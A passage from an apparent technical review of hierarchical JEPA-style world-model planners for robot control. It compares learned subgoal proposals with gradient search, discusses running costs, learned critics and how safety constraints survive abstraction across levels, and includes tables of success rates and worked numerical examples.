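The causes of HWM's own failures are harder to identify. With the cup, hand-made subgoals gave HWM only five more successes in 50 trials, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error even if all trials were independent. If the predicted subgoals were indeed worse, either the upper predictor or the upper search could be responsible. To distinguish these, one would have to keep the predictor and change only how the planner chooses macro-actions, as Xiang and Liu did in simulation.

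### Subgoals learned from recordings

Xiang and Liu call the small network that replaces HWM's upper search the head. Besides the current latent state and the goal, it receives the number of upper steps left. Its output takes the place of an encoded macro-action in the upper predictor. Training changes only the head:

1. Take a stretch of a recording and treat its last state as the goal.
2. From each recorded state, let the head and the predictor produce the next one, and compare it with the state that really followed. The average error is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tf}}$.
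3. Start again from the first state and feed each prediction back in. The average error over this whole rollout is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ro}}$.
4. Add the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tf}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ro}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

HWM's search minimises only a distance like the one in the last term, and a jump through a wall can make that distance small. The other two terms penalise the jump because no recorded agent made it. They pull each subgoal towards a state that an agent reached one upper step later.

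The head's vector has 192 or 384 components and bypasses the bounds on macro-actions. This freedom made little difference to success rates, although it might be expected to produce stranger subgoals. In one set of runs, a head limited to four-component macro-actions succeeded in 73.3% of trials on Cube, compared with 68.7% for the unrestricted head. The limited head did slightly worse on Push-T and equally well on AntMaze. HWM's search over the same kind of macro-actions, with the same pretrained model, reached 48.0% on Cube. The head's advantage over HWM on Cube therefore came from choosing macro-actions better rather than from having a wider choice.

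Another variant predicted the subgoal directly, without the upper predictor. It did about as well as the full method on three tasks but worse on AntMaze (59.3% versus 70.7%). Passing the subgoal through a model of the dynamics may keep it more realistic, though three training runs are too few to be sure.

The comparison with HWM has some limits. The baseline is the gradient-search version of HWM that came with H-JEPA, while the original HWM used sampling. Both versions ran without the penalty tying level-1 actions to the macro-action, a penalty the released planner uses on Cube and Push-T. Each of the four tasks had a fixed set of 50 simulated trials. The head proposes a single subgoal and never checks whether the lower planner can reach it. If a goal requires a route unlike any in the recordings, the head has no way to detect this.

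### Proposals close to recorded behaviour

*WARP-JEPA* leaves trained H-JEPA models unchanged but replaces the search at every level with networks that generate plans. The top-level network generates 32 plans, one macro-action at a time. H-JEPA's predictor computes the state after each macro-action, and the network uses that state to choose the next one. At the lower levels, simpler networks generate 16 short plans each. The planner then scores the plans with H-JEPA's usual cost and keeps the lowest-scoring one.

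The training loss for the proposals is a weighted sum of their predicted cost and the distance between the recorded actions and the closest proposal. The cost term puts most of its weight on the lowest-cost proposal. Because only the closest proposal has to match the recorded actions, the others can cover different routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. Averaging the 32 proposals loses this variety. On two-level Push-T, the average succeeded in 28% of trials and the lowest-cost proposal in 48%.

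The default version of WARP-JEPA and the learned head compare with search as follows for two-level models (success in %):

| Task | HWM with search | HWM with learned head | H-JEPA with search | WARP-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 51.3 | 70.4 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Push-T | 48.7 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 64.7 |
| FourRoom | 72.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| AntMaze | 35.3 | 71.1 | 45.3 | 78.7 |

Each pair of columns uses the same world model with a different planner, so a large share of the failures on Cube, FourRoom and AntMaze must come from the search. Both replacements are also faster. WARP-JEPA's episodes run 9.6 to 18.8 times faster than those of H-JEPA with search on the long tasks, and about three times faster on Cube. The learned head makes HWM's evaluation runs 1.28 to 4.39 times faster.

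Push-T is the only task where WARP-JEPA helps and the learned head doesn't. WARP-JEPA also replaces the search at level 1, and it can choose among several routes around the block, while the head produces only one answer. Either difference could explain the result. On AntMaze, replacing the level-1 search and cutting the top-level search to ten iterations was enough to raise success from 45.3% to 72.7%, so the subgoals may not have been the main problem there.

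Staying close to recorded behaviour may be what helps, but this is less clear. When training left out the distance to the recorded actions, the top-level proposals were further from those actions but had almost the same predicted cost. Success on Push-T was 42.7% instead of 48.0%, a difference that could be chance with 150 trials. There is better evidence that lowering the predicted cost does little to improve success. Five extra gradient steps cut the predicted cost of the chosen plans from 73.7 to 23.2, but success over 350 trials was 50.6% with them and 51.1% without.

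WARP-JEPA can't repair a wrong world model. With four levels on Push-T, no planner succeeded in more than 1.2% of trials. WARP-JEPA still ranks its proposals by predicted cost, so it can select one that goes through a wall if the predictor wrongly predicts that the move is possible. Near the end of an episode, when the upper levels drop out, it goes back to a short gradient search.

### Downward refinement

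Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied a similar problem in classical planning in the early 1990s. A classical planner works with explicit facts and rules, and an abstract version of a problem leaves out some conditions. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if every abstract solution to a solvable problem can be filled in to make a concrete one. A planner can then commit to the first abstract plan it finds. Without the property, it may have to go back and try another abstract plan.

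HWM and H-JEPA commit to the upper-level plan as if every upper-level solution could be carried out at the lower level. In the wall example, the straight route solves the problem at the upper level but cannot be carried out at the lower level. A classical planner would rule out this route after failing to find lower-level steps for it, but the latent planners keep no record of the failure and can select the same route again.

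To use the property, a latent planner would need definitions of success. An upper plan could count as a solution if its cost is below one threshold, and as filled in if the lower level meets every subgoal to within another. Nobody can prove that a learned model satisfies the property for every plan, but one could sample upper plans, run the lower planner on them and count how often it succeeds. The sample should come from the planner's own search, because recorded plans are feasible by construction. The success rate per subgoal would have to be high, since a plan with eight subgoals, each with an independent 95% chance of being met, would have only a 66% chance of success.

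### Reachable sets

In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed describing a high-level action by the set of states the agent could reach through the different ways of carrying it out. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every reachable state and perhaps some others, so the planner can discard a plan if the goal is outside the plan's optimistic set. The pessimistic set contains only reachable states but may miss some, so if the goal is inside it, some way of carrying out the plan must work.

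In the wall example, the agent can reach any point within two units that lies below the wall. An optimistic set that ignores the wall is the full disc of radius 2, which includes the subgoal (0, 2). An optimistic set that accounts for the wall excludes the subgoal before the lower level starts searching.

HWM and H-JEPA predict one state per macro-action, not a set of reachable states. To produce such a set, a latent planner would need a model that predicts which upper states can be reached from a given state within one upper step. Recordings provide examples for the pessimistic set, since every state that followed another was reachable from it. They provide no examples of impossible transitions, because a transition missing from the recordings may never have been tried. An optimistic set would therefore need deliberate failed attempts or knowledge of the physics. A network that generalises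 from the recordings could also include unreachable states or omit reachable ones, so its sets would be estimates without the guarantees of the classical ones.

H-JEPA's abstract subgoals make the test easier to pass, because many lower states can satisfy each of them.

### Feedback from the lower planner

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests using feedback from the lower planner when choosing subgoals, to make up for detail that the upper predictions lose. The paper doesn't specify or test a method. A simple version would add the lowest subgoal cost that level 1 can achieve to the upper cost:

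$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{upper}} + \mu \min_{a} C_{\text{sub}}(a)$$

With $\mu = 1$, the straight route in the wall example has a cost of 0.01 + 1.21 = 1.22 and the door route has a cost of 0.16, so the planner chooses the door route. This approach needs no new model, unlike a reachable set.

Checking only the first subgoal can still let the planner choose an impossible plan. For example, a plan could stay put for one macro-action and then go straight up through the wall. Its first subgoal is the agent's current position, which level 1 reaches at zero cost, so the total cost is 0.01. The planner selects this plan, the agent stands still, and the same thing can happen at the next round.

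Checking every subgoal guards against unreachable ones but takes much more computation. The two-level planner on AntMaze starts with 200 candidate plans of nine macro-actions each, so a full check would need 1,800 level-1 searches, while the current planner needs one. The planner could check only the few plans with the lowest cost, or replace the searches with fast proposals like those of WARP-JEPA. Checks on later subgoals would also have to start from predicted states, where the level-1 predictor is less accurate.

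A high subgoal cost doesn't prove that the subgoal is unreachable. The level-1 search may have missed a good plan, or its horizon may be too short for a necessary detour. A planner that rejected every high-cost subgoal would sometimes give up the only route to the goal.

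## Running costs and learned critics at upper levels

The upper planners in HWM and H-JEPA score a plan only by where it ends. A running cost, which the planner counts at every step, would also distinguish an easy route from one that drains the battery. LeCun's design has such a cost on one level but doesn't define it for the levels above. Nobody seems to have tested one at the upper level of a joint-embedding hierarchy, so the three constructions below are derivations with invented numbers. The nearest experiments come from earlier systems that learn from reward.

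### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose a robot is 10 units from its goal. The fast route takes 10 level-1 steps and costs 3 per step, for example in energy. The slow route takes 20 steps and costs 1 per step. The robot gets closer at a constant rate on both routes and stops when it arrives.

| What the planner counts | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal at the end | 0 | 0 | Tie |
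| Distance to the goal, summed over all steps | 45 | 95 | Fast |
| Running cost, summed | 30 | 20 | Slow |
| Running cost, maximum | 3 | 1 | Slow |

The slow route has both the lower sum, because it uses less energy in total, and the lower maximum, because its peak strain on the robot is lower. If it took 40 steps, its sum would be 40 and a planner using the sum would switch to the fast route, but a planner using the maximum would still choose the slow one. The sum is a better fit for limiting battery use, since every step drains the battery a little, while the maximum is better for protecting a gear that breaks under a single heavy load.

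Terver and colleagues' flat planner sums the distance to the goal along the path, and they cite efficient paths as one reason for doing so. This cost also reflects what happens on the way, but only as time spent far from the goal. In the example, this cost favors the route that uses more energy.

A running cost can't simply replace the goal cost, since a robot that stands still may use no energy at all. The planner needs both, with a weight $\eta$ between them:

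$$C = \big\|\hat z^{(2)}_H - g^{(2)}\big\|_2^2 + \eta \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \bar c_i$$

Here $\bar c_i$ is the cost of upper step $i$. With $\eta = 1$, the total cost is 20 for completing the slow route, 30 for completing the fast route, and 100 for standing still, where the squared distance stays at 100. For any $\eta$ above 5, standing still has a lower total cost than completing either route. Stopping partway can lower the total further. With $\eta = 6$, for example, going halfway along the slow route gives 25 + 60 = 85. Since latent distances have no physical unit, the designer would have to find a workable weight by trial.

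### Predicting the cost of a coarse step

The upper model doesn't predict what happens within a coarse step. The most direct way to fill the gap is to learn what the lower steps usually cost in total. For a stride $s$ and a cost $c_j$ at lower step $j$, the coarse-step cost is

$$\bar c(z, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{s} c_{ts+k} \;\Big|\; z^{(2)}_t = z,\; a^{(2)}_t = a\Big]$$

A small network can learn this function from recordings. It takes the upper state and the macro-action as input, and its training target is the sum of the costs over the stretch of recording that the macro-action covers. With squared error, the best prediction is the average, which is the expectation in the formula. If one upper step covers five lower steps, the network should predict 15 for each of the two upper steps on the fast route and 5 for each of the four on the slow route. The planner adds these predictions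 to get 30 for the fast route and 20 for the slow one.

The recordings need a cost for every step, but some costs can be computed from data already in them. The AntMaze recordings of Zhang and colleagues contain the ant's eight torque commands at every environment step, and the sum of their squares would serve as a rough measure of effort. The macro-action matters as an input here because the upper states lose most of the ant's joint positions and velocities, so an upper state alone can show where the ant is but probably not how much effort it is using.

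Even with the macro-action, the network lacks some information. If half the recorded movements with the same upper state and macro-action are gentle and cost 5, and half are jerky and cost 15, the network predicts 10, which is wrong for all of them. That may be acceptable for energy, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over a long plan.

Averaging does more harm when the plan's cost is a maximum over its steps. Suppose each of two upper steps has a peak load of either 0 or 10, with equal probability and independently. A network trained on peaks predicts 5 for both steps, so the planner expects a maximum of 5 for the plan. The true expected maximum is 7.5, because at least one step reaches 10 in three cases out of four. To calculate it, the planner would need the whole distribution of peaks for each step, not just the mean.

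### A critic for the rest of the route

A planner with a short horizon evaluates only part of the slow route. If the horizon is two upper steps, the fast route reaches the goal with a running cost of 30, while the slow route gets halfway with a running cost of 10. With $\eta = 1$ and a remaining squared distance of 25, the slow route scores 35, so the planner chooses the fast route.

An upper critic $V(z, g)$ can supply the missing part by estimating the running cost from an upper state $z$ to the goal $g$. Training can treat the last state of each recorded stretch as its goal and minimise

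$$\mathcal{L}_V = \Big(V\big(z^{(2)}_t, g\big) - \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{s} c_{ts+k} + V\big(z^{(2)}_{t+1}, g\big)\Big]\Big)^2$$

with $V = 0$ at the goal and the bracket held fixed during each update. The loss requires that the estimated cost from one state equals the cost of the next upper step plus the estimate from there. The critic can then replace the goal distance altogether:

$$C = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \bar c\big(\hat z^{(2)}_i, a^{(2)}_i\big) + V\big(\hat z^{(2)}_H, g\big)$$

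The slow route now costs 10 + 10 = 20 and the fast route 30 + 0 = 30, as they should. But waiting for two upper steps and then taking the slow route also costs 0 + 20 = 20, so a planner that replans regularly could postpone the journey indefinitely. Adding a cost of 0.1 for every lower step breaks the tie, because leaving now costs 22 and waiting first costs 23.

The critic must learn much more than the coarse-step network because it has to estimate the cost of whole routes for every goal the planner may be given. Its training targets also include its own estimates, so errors can spread from state to state.

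The critic's estimates also reflect what the recorded agents did next, which may be worse than what the planner would do. Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the goal, a fast one with a cost of 30 and a slower one with a cost of 20, and 80% of the recorded agents took the fast one. The critic assigns the junction a cost of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28. If another position offers a single route at a cost of 25, the planner goes there, although it could have reached the goal from the junction at a cost of 20. Training on the lowest-cost known continuation instead of the average would correct this. But it would also favour continuations whose cost the critic underestimates, much as a search over macro-actions favours plans whose goal cost the predictor underestimates.

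### Mapping an upper state back down

An engineer who already has a cost function for level-1 states could use it at the upper level by translating each upper state first. The mapped-down cost is

$$c_{\text{down}}\big(\hat z^{(2)}\big) = c\big(D(\hat z^{(2)})\big), \qquad D\big(E^{(2)}(z^{(1)})\big) \approx z^{(1)}$$

Here $D$ is a decoder that learns to undo the upper encoder. It needs no cost labels, and the engineer can change the cost function without retraining anything. With the coarse-step network or the critic, the engineer can change the weights on the cost terms without retraining if a separate copy of the network predicts each term, but adding a new term requires more training.

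The upper encoder may have discarded information that the cost depends on. Suppose a joint swings back and forth at speeds of 1 and −1, the cost is the square of the speed, and the upper state doesn't include the joint. A decoder trained on squared error returns the average speed, which is 0, so the cost computed from the decoded state is also 0, although the real cost is always 1. A decoder that samples several plausible lower states would do better, because the planner could average their costs.

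The decoder also receives only the states at the ends of upper steps. One level-3 step in H-JEPA covers four level-1 steps, so an overload that lasts a single level-1 step has a three-in-four chance of falling between two level-3 states.

HWM needs no decoder because its levels share a latent space, but the gaps between upper-level states remain, and upper-level predictions may still blur fast-changing details. H-JEPA has decoders, but they turn latent states into images for people to view, and the planner doesn't use them.

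### When the lower planner behaves differently

All three constructions learn from recorded behaviour, but during planning the lower level searches for its own actions. Its subgoal cost doesn't penalize rougher movement, so these actions may be less gentle than those in the recordings.

Suppose the robot's energy use grows with the square of its speed. On the slow route, the recorded agents spread each upper step evenly over five lower steps, at a cost of 5. The lower planner instead has the robot cover the same distance in two steps at 2.5 times the speed and wait for the other three. The robot still meets every subgoal, but each upper step now costs 2 × 6.25 = 12.5, so the route costs 50 instead of the predicted 20. The fast route would have been better if the robot already moves there at nearly full speed, since rushing could then add little to its cost of 30.

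H-JEPA's setup on AntMaze makes this kind of mismatch likely. The recordings come from a trained walking policy with added noise, while the level-1 search starts from random torques and improves them using only the distance to the subgoal. There is probably also a reward for reaching a subgoal early, which would add to the mismatch.

The critic's estimate may be wrong if the rest of the trajectory differs from the recordings. The mapped-down cost can miss a high cost because the decoder returns a typical lower state for a given upper state, while the lower planner may end in any state with the same encoding. For example, a hot gripper and a cold one equally satisfy a subgoal that specifies only the gripper's position.

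One remedy is to add the same running cost to the lower planner's cost. The lower planner would then choose the even pace, but it would also stop a little short of each subgoal to save energy. On the slow route, where subgoals are 2.5 units apart, it stops about 0.2 units short when the running cost has a weight of 0.1, and about 1.1 units short when the weight is 1. The other remedy is to train the upper level on what the actual lower level does. Two earlier systems do this, and one of them also provides some evidence on the first remedy.

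### Director

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a reinforcement-learning agent with two levels. Its world model learns by reconstructing images, and both levels are trained policies that choose without searching over plans, so Director isn't a joint-embedding planner.

The upper policy, the manager, picks a new goal every eight steps by choosing a short code, which a decoder turns into a state of the world model. The lower policy, the worker, picks the actions. In the standard version, the manager receives the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, while the worker receives a reward only for making the current state similar to the goal.

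The manager's training resembles the coarse-step cost and the upper critic, with rewards in place of costs:

1. The world model imagines 16 steps, in which the manager chooses twice and the worker acts.
2. The training procedure adds up the rewards within each block of eight steps.
3. Critics estimate the reward beyond the sixteenth step.

The imagined steps always use the current worker, so the sums reflect what that worker would do, apart from errors in the world model. This prevents the mismatch between old recordings and a new lower level that can build up in the slow route.

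Director has separate manager critics for the task reward and the exploration bonus. During training, it divides each return by its running standard deviation to put the two on a common scale, then combines them with weights of 1.0 and 0.1. The same method could help combine several learned costs in LeCun's design, but it doesn't determine how much damage to accept for a given amount of progress.

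In four mazes, a simulated four-legged robot received a reward only while it was at the goal, in episodes of up to 3,000 steps. Director learned all four, while the flat agent DreamerV2 learned only the smallest. An upper critic can evidently guide a worker that never sees the task reward, over far more than 16 steps. But the reward depended only on being at the goal, so these mazes don't test whether the manager can keep a running cost such as energy low.

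Hafner and colleagues also tested a variant of Director that gives the worker the task reward as well, at half weight, because the manager may be too coarse to supply low-level details. On a broad set of standard benchmarks, Director without this added reward learned many tasks but fell short of DreamerV2 on some, and the variant closed the gap completely. Energy use depends mostly on low-level details, so a lower planner would probably need its own running cost too.

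Director also already decodes each goal code into a world-model state, which is most of what a mapped-down cost needs. But the manager treats the codes as arbitrary actions and doesn't use the states they decode to. Hafner and colleagues suggest steering the manager towards goals that its critic rates highly, but they didn't test this.

### Puppeteer

Puppeteer, from *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), is closer to the joint-embedding planners. It predicts latent states without reconstructing images and searches over actions at both levels, and its creators call it JEPA-style. It controls a simulated humanoid with 56 joints.

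The lower agent learns first. Its reward measures how closely the head, hands and feet follow reference motions from 836 clips of human movement. Its weights then stay fixed while the upper agent learns a task, such as running along a corridor and jumping over gaps, from camera images. The upper agent receives the task reward, mostly for forward speed, and outputs target positions for the head, hands and feet, which the lower agent tracks.

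Each agent has its own latent space and networks that predict the reward of a step and the discounted sum of later rewards, so the upper agent has a learned critic on its own states. The upper agent trains by acting through the fixed lower agent, so its rewards already reflect the lower agent's tracking errors. However, both agents act at the same rate in the experiments, so the experiments don't test a prediction of the reward summed over several lower steps.

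Another network predicts whether the episode will end, which happens when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground. During planning, a predicted 30% chance of a fall reduces the weight of all later rewards to about 70%. A fall lowers the score only by cutting off future reward, so near the end of a 500-step episode it would hardly change the score, even if it broke a real robot.

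Puppeteer earned about as much reward as a flat agent of the same type, but most of the 46 people in a user study preferred its movements. The task reward doesn't measure how natural the movement is, so the improvement presumably comes from training the lower agent on human motion. A lower level that has learned to move gently might save energy in the same way, even if the upper level's cost has no energy term.

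The upper agent has to be trained for each task, which took four days per task. Training the lower agent took about 12 days on one graphics card, but only had to be done once. H-JEPA and HWM need no further training for a new goal image.

### Learned values in joint-embedding planners

Several recent joint-embedding planners learn a cost, but on one level. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that the distance between two latent states equals the negative of a value function:

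$$\|E(o) - E(o_g)\|_2 \approx -V(o, o_g)$$

If every step before the goal costs 1, this distance is the number of steps left. The aim is to remove the local minima that trap a planner using ordinary latent distance. A simpler version in the same paper pushes consecutive states to be one unit apart.

If each step's cost were the energy it uses instead, the distance would estimate the remaining energy. In the two-route example, it would ideally be 20 at the start. But a distance is the same in both directions, while the energy needed often depends on the direction. If climbing a ramp uses 30 units of energy and coming down uses 10, no single distance can be right for both.

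The learned temporal cost in *Time-to-Goal* and the cost adapter for the U-shaped maze are also parts of flat planners. Terver and colleagues list learned costs and hierarchical models as two separate directions for future work. The review *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise discusses value-guided planning and hierarchical planning under separate headings.

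*FF-JEPA* (2026) has a second level, which learns subgoals rather than values. A network above the world model, trained on successful demonstrations, predicts the next subgoal from earlier ones, and the lower planner minimises the distance to that subgoal. If all the demonstrators took the slow route, the robot would take it too, saving energy even though no cost penalises energy use. However, the system has no number to adjust if arriving early becomes more important than saving energy.

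No joint-embedding planner from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a learned value with more than one level, although one could easily have escaped notice in such a young literature. Testing this combination wouldn't require a new world model. The upper levels of a trained H-JEPA could stay frozen while a small network learns to predict summed squared torques from the AntMaze recordings. Comparing its predictions with the torques the planner actually uses would measure how far the lower level departs from recorded behaviour.

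## Which constraints an abstract state can express

A constraint must hold in every state along the way, whatever the goal, so a planner can't trade it off as it can trade energy for speed under a running cost. To respect a constraint, an upper planner must be able to determine from its own states and macro-actions whether a plan would break it. This can fail because the upper state lacks the necessary information, or because the violation falls between two moments the upper level predicts. The two requirements below are derived from the structure of H-JEPA. Nobody seems to have tested them on a hierarchical planner, and the nearest experiments all use a single level.

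### States with the same abstract state

Let $\phi_k$ be the chain of encoders that turns a level-1 state into a level-$k$ state, as in the projected cost. A check at level $k$ receives only $\phi_k(z)$, so it returns the same verdict for any two level-1 states with the same level-$k$ state. It can be right about both only if they agree on the constraint:

$$\phi_k(z) = \phi_k(z') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{safe}(z) = \mathrm{safe}(z')$$

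If this agreement requirement holds everywhere, a correct check exists, though a network might fail to learn it. The check assigns each level-$k$ state the verdict that its lower states share.

Each upper encoder reads the output of the level below, so two states that level 2 merges remain merged at levels 3 and 4. A constraint that fails the requirement at one level therefore fails it at every level above. This assumes that an upper encoder reads one lower state at a time, as in all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their architecture also allows an encoder to read several consecutive states. Such an encoder could compute speed from two positions, but it couldn't recover information missing from all the lower states.

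Where merged states disagree, a cautious check forbids the abstract state if any of its lower states is unsafe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the price of this caution for a safety filter, a component that accepts or refuses each proposed action. They group recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose there are three cells:

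| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

The overlap is 40%. A filter that accepts or rejects whole cells must reject B and C to catch every unsafe transition, so it also rejects 40 of the 100 safe ones. Accepting B would allow 30 of those safe transitions but also one unsafe transition.

The cells are necessary because a continuous encoder almost never gives two recorded images exactly the same latent state. Without them, the agreement requirement would appear to hold in any dataset. But a trained classifier can distinguish states within a cell, so the overlap is better for comparing encoders than for predicting how often a real filter refuses.

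### A joint limit and a keep-away rule

Two hypothetical bans show how the agreement requirement applies to H-JEPA. The first forbids the ant in AntMaze from bending an ankle beyond a certain angle. Level 1 is well placed to check this because its latent state on AntMaze encodes the ant's joint readings as well as the camera image. Probes recovered the body state less accurately at higher levels. If level 2 merges all the leg poses at a given place, a check that rejects any place with an unsafe pose forbids nearly the whole maze, since the ant could bend an ankle too far anywhere, while a check that requires only one safe pose forbids no part of it.

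This may do little harm, because the ant can usually keep its ankles within the limit on any route. It matters if one corridor contains a step that the ant can climb only by bending an ankle past the limit. Level 2 should then choose another corridor, but it lacks the information to do so.

In the second ban, the FourRoom agent must stay at least 20 pixels from the distractor. Checking this requires the positions of both dots, but the upper levels gradually lose the distractor's position. Level 1 can check the distance, but it plans only ten environment steps ahead when following a subgoal. Both dots move 2.5 pixels per step, so the distance between them can shrink by 50 pixels in that time. Level 1 therefore can't detect a coming violation until the dots are within 70 pixels of each other, when the agent may already be in a doorway with its subgoal on the far side.

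A more detailed level-3 state would help less here than with the ankle, because the ant controls its own joints but the agent's plan does not determine where the distractor will be 20 steps later. Level 3 could at best estimate the probability of a close approach.

The probe, a small two-layer network with a fixed amount of training, recovered the information for both bans poorly from the upper levels. A larger network might do better, so these results don't prove that the information is lost. The AntMaze error is also an average over 27 numbers, so the upper levels could retain the ankle angles while losing most of the others. And checking a constraint requires only a yes or no, which may be easier to recover than the angle itself.

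A successful probe can also be misleading, because a mean squared error of 0.01 on standardized positions still means a typical miss of a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 60 pixels, the miss is 6 pixels, which is enough to put the agent on the wrong side of a boundary.

Training a classifier on the constraint itself would be a more direct test, but its accuracy can be misleading when violations are rare. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, trained a simple classifier to detect overheated wax from encoded camera images. Its accuracy was 87% overall, but only 63% when the safe and unsafe classes were weighted equally, where guessing gives 50%.

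### What training for prediction keeps

Agreement on the present state is also not enough for planning. In another of their experiments, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Before pouring, both bottles are safe and look the same, so an encoder can map them to the same abstract state without violating the agreement requirement. After pouring, only the full bottle has spilled. A world model using only camera images assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake only once.

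Bisimulation is a classical way to merge states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as merging two states only if, for every action, they have the same immediate reward and the same probability of reaching each group of merged states. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) gives a version with costs, which also requires the final costs to match. Under these conditions, the best plan over merged states is also the best plan in the original problem. A constraint can replace the reward, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

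H-JEPA's prediction loss encourages the encoder to satisfy the condition on transitions, because the error is low only if the current upper state and the macro-action determine the next upper state. No part of the loss enforces the condition on rewards. SIGReg makes the states differ from one another, but not specifically in ways that matter for safety.

The loss can work against a constraint because it favours dropping unpredictable information, which may include what a safety rule depends on, such as a person's next step. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise warns that a compressed state can support image reconstruction or a good average reward and still lack the information needed to predict a hazard.

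A latent model can make accurate predictions even if the encoder has discarded information about safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose state is two numbers and whose encoder keeps only the first. The system becomes less safe as the second number grows. In one run the second number stays at zero, and in another it starts slightly above zero and grows without limit. The first number is zero throughout both runs, so their latent states and actions are identical, and the latent model predicts both runs perfectly. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one. The paper concludes that a safety margin can be enough if the hidden number stays within bounds, but that otherwise the only solution is to change what the encoder keeps.

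### Violations between coarse states

Suppose the FourRoom agent must not enter the vertical strip between $x = 110$ and $x = 140$ pixels. Probes recover the agent's position well at all four levels, so this constraint meets the agreement requirement. But an agent that walks straight from $x = 100$ reaches $x = 150$ after one level-3 step, which is 20 environment steps. Neither state is in the strip, although the agent spent 12 of those 20 steps crossing it.

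The table shows how often this happens if the agent crosses at full speed and its starting point is random relative to the strip:

| Level | Environment steps per prediction | Distance covered (pixels) | Crossings with no predicted state in the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 0% |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 70% |

Level 1 has the same problem when a strip is narrower than 12.5 pixels or when the agent cuts across a corner of a forbidden area. A more detailed upper state wouldn't help, because the state at $x = 150$ doesn't show how the agent got there.

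One remedy is to predict whether a violation occurs at any time during the upper step:

$$v(z, a) = P\big(\text{violation during the step} \;\big|\; z^{(3)}_t = z,\; a^{(3)}_t = a\big)$$

A small network can learn this from recordings in the same way as the coarse-step cost, with a target of 1 if the agent broke the rule at any of the 20 environment steps and 0 otherwise. For the strip, the labels come from recorded positions. The recordings must contain enough violations to learn from, and these are easy to collect in a simulated maze but may be expensive to collect on a real robot.

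Averaging is less of a problem here than with peak loads. The average of zeros and ones is a probability, which the planner can combine across steps. If each of six macro-actions carries a 2% risk, the whole plan has a risk of at most 12%, whether or not the risks are independent. The planner can then discard plans whose risk is above a fixed limit.

In FourRoom, one level-3 macro-action compresses 20 two-number commands into four numbers. Two paths with the same starting state and macro-action may therefore differ in whether they touch the strip, and the agreement requirement now applies to pairs of state and macro-action. If three in ten recorded paths for a pair cross a corner of the strip, the network predicts a risk of 30%, but the lower planner may take either kind of path.

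Single-level systems differ in whether they check for violations between predictions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian count an action that spans several simulator steps as failed if a violation occurs at any of those steps. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) plans parking manoeuvres with a frozen LeWM and proves a probabilistic safety guarantee, but only for the ends of action blocks. A block lasts 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle can move 0.3 metres at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Even with this gap, the full system had no violations in 288 trials. Steps at level 4 of H-JEPA are eight times as long as those at level 1. If the blocks were lengthened by the same factor, the vehicle could move 2.4 metres between checks.

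### Training an encoder to keep the constraint

Training can encourage a model to represent the information a constraint depends on. In the wax experiment, a robot arm held a pan over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With a world model trained only on camera images, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then trained a model that received only camera images but also had to reconstruct infrared images. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

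However, the new encoder's output contained no more information about the current temperature than the old one's. The filter also intervened earlier, and at less consistent temperatures, than a filter with an infrared camera. The model had probably learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't determine the temperature because the images didn't show it. These models reconstruct images, so the result may not apply to a JEPA.

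Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three ways to use safety labels in training on a visual navigation task, with the same limit on how often each filter could accept an unsafe action. The first trained a classifier on top of a frozen world model, the second added the labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the planner reached the most goals with it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes the second design for a JEPA, with a training objective that combines latent prediction with predictions of collisions, getting stuck and failure.

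In the parking experiments, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues used LeWM, a JEPA trained without safety labels, and kept it frozen. They added a network that predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle from LeWM's predicted latent states, and a large penalty for plans with a predicted collision. Between 12.5% and 41.7% of episodes were still unsafe, depending on the task. The latent states may have lost information needed to avoid collisions, but prediction errors and a finite penalty can also let unsafe plans through.

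JEPA-Shield avoided violations with the same kind of frozen encoder, but it found obstacles using the encoder's patch outputs, one vector for each small square of the image. H-JEPA's level 2 receives only a single vector that summarises the whole image. The level-1 encoder could therefore contain information about obstacles that never reaches the upper levels.

For H-JEPA, the simplest change would be to add the violation prediction to the loss at each level:

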